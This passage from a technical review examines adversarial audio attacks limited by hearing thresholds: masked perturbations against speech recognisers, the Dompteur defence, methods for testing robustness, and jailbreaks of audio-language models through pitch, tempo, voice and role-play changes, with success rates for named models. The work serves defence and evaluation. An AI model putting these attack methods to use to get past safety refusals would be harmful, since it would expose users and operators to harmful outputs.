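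The rating test's rules exclude anyone who repeatedly scores the original low or the worst version high, and Schönherr and colleagues dropped three people for this reason. This is sensible when comparing sound quality, but it can remove people who don't hear the noise, so the test cannot estimate how common they are.

A year later, Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, a recogniser based entirely on a neural network. Their method penalised any noise above the masking threshold. Lingvo transcribed all 1,000 altered recordings exactly as the attackers intended.

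*Beyond L_p clipping* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) extended masking to recognisers that take the raw waveform as input. Earlier attacks had applied the mask inside the step that converts sound into frequencies, which these newer recognisers lack. Abdullah and colleagues instead calculated the perturbation's spectrum separately and turned down each component that exceeded the threshold. Their attack produced the exact target phrase every time with DeepSpeech, which they treated as if it had no frequency step, and 76% of the time with Wav2Letter, which has none.

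They also argued against capping the size of each sample. Such a cap cuts off the peaks of the added wave, which creates new and often unpleasant harmonics, and it doesn't account for the ear being more sensitive to some frequencies than others. In their listening test, 100 people recruited online compared six masked clips with versions made by Carlini and Wagner's attack. For each pair, between 83% and 97% said Carlini and Wagner's version was noisier.

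The participants never compared the masked clips with clean recordings, so the test can't show that the noise was inaudible. The noise may also have exceeded the threshold, because the algorithm that Abdullah and colleagues published limits the noise added at each step but not the total, which could build up over many steps.

### What listeners heard

Qin and colleagues, in an online test, and Ettenhofer and colleagues, in a test with 25 listeners, did compare masked attacks with clean recordings. The table lists the results for masked attacks, attacks without masking and, in the last column, masked attacks also designed to survive room echo.

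| Result | Study | Original | Masked attack | Attack without masking | Masked attack for rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single clip heard as clean | Qin and colleagues | 81% | 77% | 34% | 17% |
| Single clip heard as clean | Ettenhofer and colleagues | 82% | 36% | 14% | 6% |
| Judged identical to the original | Qin and colleagues | 85% | 76% | 24% | 29% |
| Judged identical to the original | Ettenhofer and colleagues | 90% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
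| Original picked from a pair | Qin and colleagues | – | 66% | 82% | 89% |
| Original picked from a pair | Ettenhofer and colleagues | – | 80% | 80% | 86% |

Masking made the noise less noticeable in both studies. In Ettenhofer and colleagues' study, listeners ranked the masked attack higher for quality than the unmasked one, even though its noise was much stronger. The signal-to-noise ratio averaged 7 dB with masking and 23 dB without it, so the masked noise had nearly 40 times as much energy relative to the speech. These results are strong evidence that masking thresholds predict what people hear better than the total amount of noise does.

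The masked attack was nevertheless easy to notice in that study, and much harder to notice in Qin and colleagues' study. This may be because Ettenhofer and colleagues used a more permissive model, which accounted for noise-like maskers, such as the hiss of an "s", hiding more than tones do. Qin and colleagues treated every masker as a tone, which gives a lower and therefore safer threshold.

The listeners and conditions differed too. Most of Ettenhofer and colleagues' listeners were young adults in quiet surroundings, and their survey page displayed a small picture of each clip's waveform, which may have helped them detect some of the noise. The two research groups also attacked different recognisers, one of which may have needed more noise than the other. Because there were so many differences, the results don't show how much each one mattered.

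Both studies penalised noise above the threshold but weighed that penalty against the need to produce the target phrase, so the final recordings could still exceed the threshold. The listening tests therefore don't show how audible noise would be if it always stayed below the threshold.

Attacks that have to work in a room need more noise. Qin and colleagues' ordinary masked attack never succeeded in simulated rooms. Their version designed for rooms succeeded about half the time, but listeners reported noise in it 83% of the time. In the same session, listeners reported noise in only 6% of untouched clips, compared with 19% in the earlier session, and Qin and colleagues suggest that hearing obviously noisy clips had made the clean ones easier to recognise. Ettenhofer and colleagues also tried their attacks in a real office, with the loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone, and the average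 word error rate on the target phrases was at least 94% for every version.

### Why a codec's threshold can be too loose

A codec compresses and decompresses audio, and is designed to make music sound good at a given file size. The noise it adds comes mainly from rounding. An attack algorithm searches for the noise that most affects a model, and it benefits from adding as much as the threshold allows. A threshold that works well for rounding noise may therefore be too loose for optimised noise.

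Noise that is inaudible in each frequency band may be audible when it occupies many bands at once. Suppose the noise in each of 20 bands has a d′ of 0.3. A listener who heard the noise in only one band would be right 58% of the time in a two-interval test. If the bands combine by the root-sum-of-squares rule, the total d′ is 1.34, and a listener who heard all 20 would be right 83% of the time. The masking calculation checks each bin separately and doesn't limit the total.

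The effect of the noise also depends on its phase. In the worked example, the limit at 1,000 Hz is 8.4 dB below the masking harmonic, which allows a perturbation with 38% of the harmonic's amplitude. This makes the harmonic 2.8 dB louder if the two waves are in step and 4.2 dB quieter if they are opposed. A 2.8 dB boost is about the threshold for noticing a change in one band of steady noise. Rounding errors are unlikely to stay in step with a harmonic for long, but an optimised perturbation can.

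A masking threshold calculated over a long window can be wrong for short sounds. The burst of a "t" may last only a few milliseconds, yet the calculation assigns one threshold to the whole 128-millisecond window around it. Noise under that threshold may begin during the silence before the burst, where nothing masks it. Codec engineers call this fault pre-echo, and many codecs reduce it by switching to shorter windows for sudden sounds.

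Masking limits can fail during pauses even if the listener doesn't turn up the volume. Qin and colleagues' formula, as printed, sets the loudest frequency bin in every window to 96 dB. In a pause, that would treat faint room noise as a loud masker and allow far too much added noise around it. Schönherr and colleagues avoided this by using one reference level for the whole recording.

### A stricter limit: the 2025 study of speech denoisers

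In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) attacked four speech denoisers, programs that remove background noise from recordings and calls. They tried to make the denoisers turn clear speech into gibberish without audibly changing the input. Because listeners had noticed earlier masked attacks, the researchers lowered the masking thresholds, in most experiments by 12 dB, which cuts the permitted noise power to about one sixteenth.

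Schwarzer and colleagues also included masking over time, in which a loud sound can hide a quieter one that comes shortly after it or, for a much briefer period, just before it. They used either the threshold from simultaneous sounds or the one from earlier and later sounds, whichever was higher, so the attacker can add louder noise around loud sounds. Only the 12 dB reduction makes the limit stricter.

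Their attack scaled down every component that exceeded the threshold, leaving its phase unchanged, rather than relying on a penalty. Their listening test is therefore a better check on the limit itself than the earlier tests were.

Three of the four denoisers were vulnerable in every setting tested, from nearly silent backgrounds to noisy rooms with echo. The fourth, Full-SubNet+, was harder to attack, but only because the attack's calculations became numerically unstable. Tightening the limit weakened the attacks mainly in recordings with little background noise, and every limit that Schwarzer and colleagues tried still allowed substantial damage on average.

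The ABX listening test used a tighter masking limit and had 15 participants, all audio and multimedia researchers from an industrial laboratory. Each heard 12 pairs of five-second clips. They were right 59% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. The one-sided 95% lower bound was 47.8%, so the result was not significantly better than guessing.

Schwarzer and colleagues conclude that the noise is "generally imperceptible", but this overstates their result. An ABX score near 60% corresponds to a d′ of about 1, so if 59% is close to the true average, the noise was about one JND rather than well below it. They acknowledge that a less conservative statistical test might have found a significant difference.

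Scores also varied substantially between people and between clips. Some of that variation must be chance, because each person gave only 12 answers. But if the noise really is easier to hear in some clips, an average over all the clips is a poor basis for a limit. A designer would need to find those clips and retest them with new listeners.

A stricter limit was harder to maintain in simulated rooms, where Schwarzer and colleagues could lower the thresholds by only 6 dB instead of 12, and slight crackling became audible in the speech. They argue that people would barely notice it in real settings, which may be true for someone on a call but not for someone with the original recording.

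A designer can measure how far to lower the thresholds by playing optimised perturbations to listeners at several levels. Random noise shaped to fit under the thresholds is much easier to produce, but it might not include the combinations an attack algorithm finds.

### Dompteur: removing what people cannot hear

Schönherr and colleagues suggested in 2018 that training a recogniser on MP3-encoded speech would not eliminate its weaknesses but might move them into the range people can hear. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues built a defence on this idea in *DOMPTEUR* (2021). If a recogniser never receives the parts of a recording that people can't hear, an attacker has to put the noise where people can hear it.

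Dompteur calculates the masking thresholds of each incoming recording and deletes every component at or below them. It also removes frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz. The recogniser, a version of Kaldi, is trained on speech passed through the same filters. A setting called Φ raises the cutoff, so at Φ = 12 Dompteur also deletes components up to 12 dB above the threshold.

Ordinary Kaldi apparently uses sound that people can't hear. Its word error rate on clean speech rose from 5.90% to 8.74% when Eisenhofer and colleagues removed the components below the masking threshold. Dompteur had learned to do without these components. Its error rate at Φ = 0 was 6.10%, and it rose only to 6.33% when they turned the masking filter off.

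Eisenhofer and colleagues then attacked Dompteur themselves, with full knowledge of the defence and no limit on the noise. They tried to make it transcribe 50 speech clips as the same short command. The table gives their best result for each clip across four versions of the attack. The signal-to-noise ratio is an average over 16-millisecond segments of the successful attacks, and a negative value means the noise is stronger than the speech.

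| System and attack | Successful attacks | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi, attack without masking | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Ordinary Kaldi, masked attack | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 of 50 | – |

The original masked attack, which was not adapted to Dompteur, never worked against it. Eisenhofer and colleagues also played adapted attacks to 355 people online, who could easily tell them from clean recordings and from attacks on ordinary Kaldi.

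The study's headline figure is that Dompteur forced attackers to add 24.33 dB more noise on average. This compares the masked attack on ordinary Kaldi with the attack on Dompteur at Φ = 12, where only two attempts succeeded. At Φ = 0, which removes only the sound that the model predicts people can't hear, all 50 attacks succeeded with about 5 dB more noise than the masked attack on ordinary Kaldi. Because the 24.33 dB figure comes from a setting that stops nearly all the attacks, it is a poor guide to how noisy a typical successful attack would be.

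Aggressive filtering also makes the recogniser less accurate. At Φ = 14, Dompteur's word error rate on clean speech was 7.83%, about a third higher than ordinary Kaldi's. Eisenhofer and colleagues tested only 50 recordings, so they caution that attacks using others might still succeed at this setting.

Attacks were easier to hide in music than in speech. At Φ = 0, all 50 attacks hidden in music succeeded, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 26.4 dB. The attack without masking on ordinary Kaldi had succeeded with 45 of the same clips at 23.3 dB, so attacking the defended system took slightly less noise. At Φ = 12, only three attacks succeeded, and the ratio fell to 1.9 dB. Protecting a device in a room with music playing would require one of Dompteur's stronger settings.

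Dompteur's filters are unlikely to help much against small changes in pitch, tempo or level. These changes affect the loud parts of a recording, which the filters have to keep for the recogniser to transcribe the words. A recogniser that makes mistakes after a 17-cent pitch shift would need a different defence, such as training on pitch-shifted speech.

Forcing attackers to use audible noise also protects people only if someone hears it and becomes suspicious, so Dompteur offers little protection against a user who attacks the model directly.

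## Testing a model over the whole set

An evaluator with a finished transformation set, such as the five-operation ellipsoid with a total limit of one JND unit, wants to know whether any setting inside it makes the model fail. For a recording x with correct output y, this means looking for the setting θ that gives the highest value of

L(f(T(x; θ)), y)

where f is the model and L is a score that rises as the output gets worse. The set contains infinitely many settings, and the evaluator can try only some of them. A single failure shows that the model is not robust over the set. Finding none proves much less, and how much depends on how the evaluator searched.

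Some models, including many audio-language models, can give different answers to the same recording. If such a model wrongly complies with a spoken request 1% of the time, 3,000 altered versions will produce about 30 failures even if the alterations have no effect. The evaluator should switch off the model's randomness where possible. Otherwise, the evaluator should run the original recording as many times as all the altered versions combined, and retest each setting that produced a failure.

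### Grids and random draws

A grid covers every combination of a few values for each parameter. Five parameters at five values each give 5⁵, or 3,125, versions of a recording. If the values are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 JND units, only 221 of these versions fall within the ellipsoid, so the test takes little computation. But the full grid grows quickly. Ten parameters at five values each give almost 9.8 million versions, and five parameters over the same range in steps of 0.1 units give about 4.1 million.

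A coarse grid can miss a large region of failures. A round region with a radius of 0.44 units would fit between the 221 points without touching any of them, even though it fills 1.7% of the ellipsoid. If 221 points were drawn at random instead, at least one would land in that region about 98% of the time. Grids are better for showing where failures begin, for example at half a unit of pitch shift regardless of the other settings.

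Testing on a grid can rule out failures between the grid points only if the evaluator knows how fast the model's output can change. On the full grid of 3,125 points, every setting is within 0.56 JND units of a tested one. If the model's margin (how far its output is from becoming wrong) can shrink by at most K per JND unit, a margin above 0.56 · K at every tested point rules out failures everywhere. For a large neural network, any K that an evaluator can prove is usually far too large to be useful.

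Random draws give a statistical guarantee instead. If the model fails at a share p of the settings, the chance that n independent draws contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 draws, this chance is 5% when p is 0.99%. After 300 clean draws, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the model fails at no more than about 1% of the settings. For n clean draws, the limit is roughly 3/n.

| Clean random draws | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Chance of missing failures at 1 setting in 10,000 |
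|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 97% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 74% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

The last column matters because attackers don't have to choose settings at random or stop after 300. If one setting in 10,000 makes the model fail, an attacker who makes 30,000 random tries has a 95% chance of finding a failure. An attacker who uses the model's outputs to guide the search may need far fewer tries.

Uniform draws from the ellipsoid also rarely test a single operation near full strength. Half of the draws have a total above 0.87 units, which is close to the limit, but nearly all of these combine several operations. Only about one draw in 430 shifts the pitch by more than 0.9 units (15 cents) in either direction, so half of all 300-draw tests would contain no such shift. The evaluator should therefore also test each operation alone at full strength in both directions, which takes only ten more runs.

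The 1% limit applies only to the recording under test. If an evaluator draws a new recording each time, the limit applies to the average over recordings, and the model could still fail at every setting for one recording in 200.

### Probabilistic verification

Counting failures ignores how close the model came to failing on the other draws. *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues, 2026) uses that information to get a tighter limit. It studies a detector that classifies speech as genuine or synthetic and gives a probability for each class.

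Let Z be the probability that the detector gives to the correct class after a random transformation. Its answer is wrong when Z is below 1/2. For any negative number t,

share of wrong answers ≤ average of e^(t · (Z − 1/2))

This is a Chernoff bound. The exponential is above 1 for every wrong answer and never negative, so its average is at least the share of wrong answers. With t = −20, a draw with Z = 0.9 adds only 0.0003 to the sum, while one with Z = 0.4 adds 7.4. The method tries many values of t and keeps the one that gives the lowest bound.

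The true average is unknown, so Kushnir and colleagues estimate it from k groups of n draws. They take the largest group average and divide it by 0.9 to leave a margin. The chance that the result is still too low is at most

(1 + n · 0.1² / c²)^(−k)

where c is the standard deviation of the exponential divided by its mean. With 40 groups of 500 draws, this chance is about 2 in 100 million if c is 3, but 14% if c is 10. Splitting the draws into groups helps a great deal. In one test with a low-pass filter, the average chance of error was below one in a trillion with 40 groups of 500, and 1 in 2,000 with a single group of 20,000.

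Kushnir and colleagues aim for a total error chance of one in a million, but that figure is too optimistic for rare failures. The method estimates c from the same draws, using an approximation designed for bell-shaped data. Suppose a detector is confident and right at every setting except one in 10,000, where it is confident and wrong. A sample of 20,000 draws would miss those settings about 14% of the time. The estimate of c would then be close to zero, and the method could certify a failure rate below 0.001%, a tenth of the true rate. Without assuming anything about the shape of the data, 20,000 draws with no failures can't support a limit below 0.015% at 95% confidence.

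The main experiment used 300 clips from ASVspoof 5, a collection of genuine and synthetic speech. A clip counted as certified if the detector classified the original correctly and the method put the failure rate below a chosen limit with enough confidence. The table gives the share of clips certified at a strict and a loose limit, with the ranges converted using the cautious thresholds of 17 cents, 5% and 1 dB.

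| Transformation | Range | Range in JND units | Certified below 0.001% | Certified below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch shift | ±6 semitones | ±35 | 58.7% | 62.3% |
| Time stretch | 0.75 to 1.35 times | about ±6 | 81.0% | 89.0% |
| Level | ±10 dB | ±10 | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Level | −10 to +20 dB | −10 to +20 | 88.0% | 89.3% |
| Level, low-pass filter and random noise together | ±10 dB for level | – | 57.3% | 68.0% |

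These ranges are far above hearing thresholds. Six semitones is about five times the threshold even for natural sentences. The pitch and time ranges also go beyond the detector's training, which included shifts of up to four semitones and speeds from 0.8 to 1.25 times normal.

The results are therefore weak evidence about changes below the JND. Only 2.8% of draws between −600 and +600 cents, or about 570 of the 20,000, fall within 17 cents of the original pitch. If all the failures were among them, a clip certified below 0.001% over the whole range could fail on up to 0.035% of the small shifts. That rate is still low, so certification provides some reassurance. The detector may also handle small shifts well on clips that were not certified. An experiment limited to ±17 cents could test this and would be easy to run with the same method.

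The detector may still be right about a clip that has no certificate. Kushnir and colleagues acknowledge that a loose bound can be hard to distinguish from a fragile model. The low score for the three operations together is hard to interpret because the experiment did not test that kind of noise alone, which may have caused most of the drop.

### Searching for the worst setting

Black-box optimisation uses the model's outputs to choose what to try next. A genetic algorithm, for example, keeps the settings that bring the model closest to failure, combines them, changes them slightly and tests the results. It needs a graded score, such as the probability of the correct transcript, but not access to the model's internal workings. If the evaluator sees only whether the model refused a request, the search can't rank the settings until one makes the model fail.

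Gradients are more efficient when the evaluator has the model's weights and differentiable audio effects, meaning software that can calculate how each output sample changes with each parameter. The chain rule then gives the direction in which the error grows fastest:

∂L/∂θ = Σᵢ (∂L/∂x′ᵢ) · (∂x′ᵢ/∂θ)

For a level change, x′ᵢ = g · xᵢ and the last factor is xᵢ. The factor is nearly as easy to compute for filters. It is harder to compute for pitch and tempo software that cuts and rejoins pieces of the recording, because a tiny change in a parameter can move a cut to a different place. If a step takes the setting outside the ellipsoid, the evaluator scales it back to the edge.

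A gradient search can stop at a setting that is only locally the worst. For rotated and shifted images, Engstrom and colleagues found that gradient methods could not reliably find the worst case, and that a grid search over their three parameters lowered accuracy more. With five parameters, it is sensible to test several thousand random settings and start an optimiser from the worst of them.

*Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, a 2026 conference paper by Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues, describes a search for filters that make audio classifiers fail. Each filter has one gain for each frequency band of the spectrogram that the classifier receives, with 128 bands for the PaSST model and 64 for CNN14. Each gain stays constant throughout the recording and must lie between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The filters have far too many parameters to test on a grid, since trying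 five values for each of 64 bands would give a 45-digit number of filters.

If the spectrogram holds amplitudes, ε = 0.1 allows a band to rise by 0.8 dB or fall by 0.9 dB, and ε = 0.3 allows a rise of 2.3 dB or a fall of 3.1 dB. If it holds power, these figures are half as large. A gain of 0.8 dB is well below the 2.8 dB threshold for one band, but if each of 64 bands contributed a d′ of 0.2, the combined d′ would be 1.6 under the root-sum-of-squares rule. Dettmer and colleagues published sound examples and describe filters with a small ε as not easily noticeable. They did not run a listening test, but they recommend one.

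The classifiers' tasks were to recognise instruments in NSynth (a collection of 305,979 notes), everyday sounds in ESC-50, and 35 spoken words in SpeechCommands. Accuracy fell substantially on all three, even for small values of ε. The models had been trained with random changes in level and with parts of the spectrogram missing, but this was not enough to protect them.

The gradient search did significantly more damage than random search in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, the exception being CNN14 on NSynth. A better search might do even more damage, because the formula Dettmer and colleagues printed is not the exact gradient. It sums the derivatives over time without weighting them by the band's energy at each moment.

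Their experiment also included ε = 1, where the worst filter is obvious because setting every gain to zero erases the recording. Neither search found this filter reliably. Finding no failures with an optimiser therefore doesn't prove that there are none. As Dettmer and colleagues note, a model's accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy.

### Prosody and weak components

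Two older attacks also changed properties of the speech instead of adding noise. They show how much a guided search can achieve, but neither used hearing thresholds as limits.

*SMACK* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2023) altered prosody, the pattern of pitch, timing and loudness in speech. A neural network regenerated each recording with a different prosody, and a black-box search looked for a version that a speech recogniser would transcribe as a chosen phrase. Across five recognisers, including commercial ones from Google and Microsoft, the attack succeeded 84.9% of the time and needed 1,157 queries on average. An older additive attack used about 9,620 queries on a sample of the same phrases. SMACK also made two speaker-recognition systems accept the voice as that of another chosen person in 99.2% of attempts.

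Success was less likely when the chosen phrase sounded very different from the original, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the limit on what prosody can change. When they played the recordings through a loudspeaker without further adjustment, the success rate fell from 57% at half a metre to 30% at two metres.

Yu and colleagues had 168 people listen to some of the recordings. Listeners made errors in 4.7% of the words in the SMACK recordings, 2.2% in the originals and 18.8% in recordings from Carlini and Wagner's additive attack. On a five-point quality scale, the three types of recording scored 3.58, 3.77 and 1.89, in that order. In the speaker test, listeners heard an altered recording and a genuine one of the person it was meant to imitate, and in 92% of answers they correctly judged that the speakers were different people.

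These results show that the speech remained clear and fairly natural. The changes were probably audible, but nobody tested this by comparing an altered recording with its own original. Yu and colleagues don't give the changes in cents or per cent, so an evaluator can't convert them to JND units. A set that allows only one pitch shift and one tempo change for the whole recording would not contain SMACK's changes anyway, because SMACK varies the prosody from moment to moment.

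In the Kenansville attack, Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019, *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*) split each recording into components, such as sine waves, and deleted those weaker than a cutoff. They aimed for any wrong transcript, not a particular one. The cutoff was the only main parameter, so they could repeatedly halve its range of possible values and stop after at most 15 queries.

Abdullah and colleagues found that, with enough distortion, every recogniser they tested got at least 85% of single words wrong. They considered the audio still comprehensible at that level of distortion, judging it by the average squared difference from the original and using the error introduced by a mobile-phone codec as the cutoff. This measure is another poor guide to what people hear. Altering one speech sound, about 31 milliseconds long on average, could also make a recogniser get the following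 words wrong.

Abdullah and colleagues had 61 people transcribe a phone conversation of about a minute in which only some parts were altered. Average accuracy was 98% for the unaltered parts and 90% for the altered ones. They report no significant difference, because p was 0.024 and they had set the significance level at 0.01 in advance. At the usual level of 0.05, it would have been significant. The test also measured only comprehension, and only over a telephone line.

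*Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) later applied Kenansville to newer recognisers and found a much weaker effect, with little increase in errors when the signal-to-noise ratio was above 20 dB. Below that, people could easily hear the change. The paper suggests that the original recordings may have been of lower quality and so already hard for the recognisers. *Attacks as Defenses* (2022) adds that some of the wrong transcripts sound similar to the correct ones. Kenansville therefore seems to reveal a weakness of older recognisers or poor recordings, and is weak evidence that current recognisers fail on changes people can't hear.

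### Training on the transformations

A developer can add the versions a model misclassifies to its training data, with their correct labels. Dettmer and colleagues did this for PaSST, searching for new filters throughout training. They trained one model for each ε from 0.1 to 1.0. All resisted the filters much better than the original, including those trained with a very small ε. Their accuracy still declined when the test filters were stronger than those in training. Models trained on ESC-50 remained more vulnerable than those trained on the other two datasets, perhaps because ESC-50 provided only 1,200 training clips.

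The training slightly reduced accuracy on unaltered recordings, mainly for models trained with a large ε, and took up to ten times as long. The improvement may also be overstated, because the same search produced the filters for training and testing. A model can learn to withstand one search method and remain vulnerable to a better one, so a fair test would also include randomly drawn filters and a different optimiser.

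Training against Kenansville reduced accuracy on normal speech much more. In the published version of their study, Abdullah and colleagues trained keyword recognisers on speech without its weaker components. The models became less sensitive to the attack, but removing everything below 2% of the strongest component reduced their accuracy on normal speech from 85% to 78.6%, and a cutoff of 32% reduced it to 37.8%. Each accuracy figure comes from only 200 clips, and the researchers warn against drawing general conclusions. Dompteur, which removes components that masking makes inaudible, lost far less accuracy at its mildest setting, so the loss may depend on whether people can hear the removed components.

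Training on one transformation can help with a related one. In *DeePen* (2025), retraining deepfake detectors on pitch shifts helped slightly more with time-stretched recordings than with pitch-shifted ones, and retraining them on time stretching helped nearly as much with pitch-shifted recordings as with time-stretched ones. The two operations may leave similar traces of processing.

Retraining on pitch shifts or time stretching did little for recordings with added noise. The detector retrained on pitch shifts improved about one thirtieth as much on Gaussian noise as on pitch shifts, and the one retrained on time stretching improved even less on Gaussian noise. Retraining on background noise helped with Gaussian noise but had almost no effect on pitch or time changes. The noise was random, not optimised against the detector.

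Some evidence suggests a benefit in the other direction. In *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*, Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018) found that recognisers trained on small additive perturbations performed better under ordinary noise and across different recording channels. Combined with another training method, this reduced the word error rate on Aurora-4, a test of noisy speech, by a relative 23%. A difference between microphones acts largely like a filter, so additive training may help with mild equalisation, but Sun and colleagues didn't search for the worst filter.

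None of these experiments trained a model on a set limited by hearing thresholds and then attacked it with optimised additive perturbations. The closest audio evidence, from DeePen, suggests that training on small pitch and tempo changes can't be relied on to protect a model from added noise.

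## Which attacks on audio-language models the set contains

The transformation set allows small changes in pitch, tempo, group delay, level and the balance between frequencies, up to a total of one JND unit. People who attack audio-language models can also use methods outside this set, such as having a panicked voice read the request, adding noise computed for one particular model, or wording the request more cleverly.

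The set contains only the attacks that meet two conditions. A listener who has the original audio cannot detect the change, and a few bounded transformations can produce it.

| Attack class | Can a listener detect the change? | Can a few bounded transformations produce it? | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small signal edits, such as a 10-cent pitch shift | Barely, if at all | Yes | Yes |
| Large signal edits, such as speech 25% faster | Yes | Yes, with wider limits; added noise, echo and compression need extra operations | No |
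| Changes of delivery or voice | Yes | Mostly not; a steady speed-up is an exception | No |
| Optimised additive noise | Depends on how the attacker limits it | No | No |
| Sound outside the hearing range | Not if it stays there | Only with an extra operation that adds a tone | No |
| Harmful wording | Yes, because the words are different | No | No |

### Edit sizes and thresholds

Whether a signal edit counts as small or large depends on the threshold. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* is a good worked example because it lists the settings of most of its edits. The paper surveys attacks and reports tests of some of them on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection. Speech software converted the requests to audio in a neutral male voice, and audio software then made edited versions using nine kinds of operation: tempo, pitch, level, dynamic range, equalisation,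 noise, echo, compression or resampling, and added silence.

The table gives four of these operations in JND units, using strict and lenient thresholds. The strict thresholds are the cautious ones from the five-operation set. The lenient thresholds are 7% for pitch in natural sentences, and Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer's results for level and boosts in sentences. The tempo threshold is 5% in both cases.

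| Edit | Smallest step | JND units, strict | JND units, lenient | Largest step | JND units, strict | JND units, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempo | 6% faster | 1.2 | 1.2 | 25% faster | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Pitch | 4% up (68 cents) | 4.0 | 0.6 | 20% up (316 cents) | 18.6 | 2.7 |
| Level | 3 dB up | 3 | 1.5 | 12 dB down | 12 | 6 |
| Boost at 3 kHz | 9 dB | 3.2 | 0.9–1.3 | – | – | – |

The smallest tempo steps, 6% in either direction, are just above the threshold for speech. The smallest pitch steps are two to four times the threshold for synthetic vowels but little more than half the threshold for sentences. Re and colleagues' threshold of 70 cents for a series of vowels falls between the smallest upward pitch step (68 cents) and the smallest downward one (71 cents).

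The set therefore includes or excludes the same 4% shift depending on which published threshold the designer chose. The stricter threshold is safer because a listener may replay a single vowel.

The choice makes almost no difference to this test, which hardly ever used one edit alone. If the software chose every setting with equal probability, the average version combined nearly eight of the nine operations. Even if a 4% pitch shift and every setting for dynamic range, compression and silence were inaudible, only about one in 43,000 of the 55.7 million possible combinations would be inaudible. The test used 1,900 edited versions, so there is roughly a 96% chance that every one had an audible change, and the results are therefore evidence about large edits rather than small ones.

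### One edit or the best of many

Each model received 20 versions of every request, one unedited and 19 edited, and an attack counted as a success if any version produced a harmful answer. Averaged over ten open models, the attack success rate was 7.1% with the unedited recording alone and 22.3% with all 20 versions.

When a model had refused the unedited request, at least one of the 19 edited versions succeeded about 16% of the time. The paper doesn't report the average success rate of a single version, but it must lie between 0.9%, if exactly one version worked in each of those cases, and 16%, if all 19 did. The paper gives each setting's share of the successful versions, but warns that these shares do not measure the effect of any one setting.

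The table gives the rates for each model. "Delivery and language" is a similar search over 20 versions that differ in voice, emotion, accent, speed and language. "Role-play wording" is a single try with the request placed in a role-playing scenario.

| Model | Unedited | Signal edits, best of 20 | Delivery and language, best of 20 | Role-play wording, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22% | 62% | 55% | 5% |
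| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 1% | 3% | 32% | 12% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat-8B | 0% | 3% | 44% | 37% |
| MiDashengLM-7B | 13% | 37% | 60% | 52% |
| MOSS-Audio-4B | 1% | 6% | 12% | 9% |
| MOSS-Audio-8B | 7% | 34% | 59% | 35% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 2% | 13% | 53% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 0% | 1% | 24% | 45% |
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | 6% | 24% | 53% | 75% |
| Voxtral-Small-24B | 19% | 40% | 66% | 86% |
| Average | 7.1% | 22.3% | 45.8% | 37.6% |

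Signal edits worked mainly on models that were already unreliable at refusing. For the four models that answered at most 1% of the unedited requests, the edits raised the answer rate by no more than five percentage points. For the four that answered 7% or more, they raised it by 21 to 40 points. The edits probably change decisions that were already close. The other two attacks don't follow this pattern. Fun-Audio-Chat-8B refused every unedited request but answered 44% of them in the search over delivery and language.

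*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 246 harmful requests, which succeeded 21.5% of the time as plain speech and 17.0% as text. One attack applied six kinds of audio edit at preset strengths, giving 18 versions of each request. Another tried 600 random variations. GPT-4o-Audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller model called DiVA withstood the 18 versions fairly well, but often failed against the 600. The second attack also used more complex combinations of edits, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its success came from the extra tries.

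Jailbreak-AudioBench, another benchmark of edited speech, also covers accents. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* reports that certain accents in this benchmark made the SALMONN family of models noticeably less robust. Peng and colleagues also found that accents other than American tended to raise the attacks' success rate.

*Audio Jailbreak* replaced random choice with a guided search. Its benchmark, AJailBench, contains 1,495 spoken requests that already use jailbreak wording, so the edits could only add to an existing attack. The search adjusted one number for the combination of edits and another for their strength, to make the model's answer as unlike a refusal as possible. The edits had to preserve the meaning of the request, which is a much looser limit than inaudibility. In a test of speed changes, the meaning survived from about 0.6 to 1.2 times normal speed, or roughly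 ten JND units slower to four units faster.

| Model | Answers without a refusal phrase: before and after edits | Answers that break policy: before and after edits |
|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | 35.6% → 43.3% | 57.7% → 47.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 49.1% → 52.6% | 66.4% → 53.7% |
| DiVA | 58.0% → 67.4% | 58.0% → 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.1% → 73.7% | 77.3% → 75.3% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% → 31.4% | 35.0% → 24.9% |

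The paper's attack success rate, the first of these measures, counts any answer without a phrase such as "Sorry, I can't" as a success. This rate rose for all five models. But answers that broke policy became less common for all five, and answers became less relevant to the request. Some of the models were probably misunderstanding the audio rather than complying with the request. The average harmfulness score rose slightly for four models, however, so the edits may have made some answers more harmful.

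The starting rates are also uncertain. SALMONN's rate before any edits is 13.7% in the paper's main results but 35.6% in its before-and-after comparison. That gap is larger than any of the reported increases. These results are weak evidence that signal edits defeat a model's safety training.

### Delivery and voice

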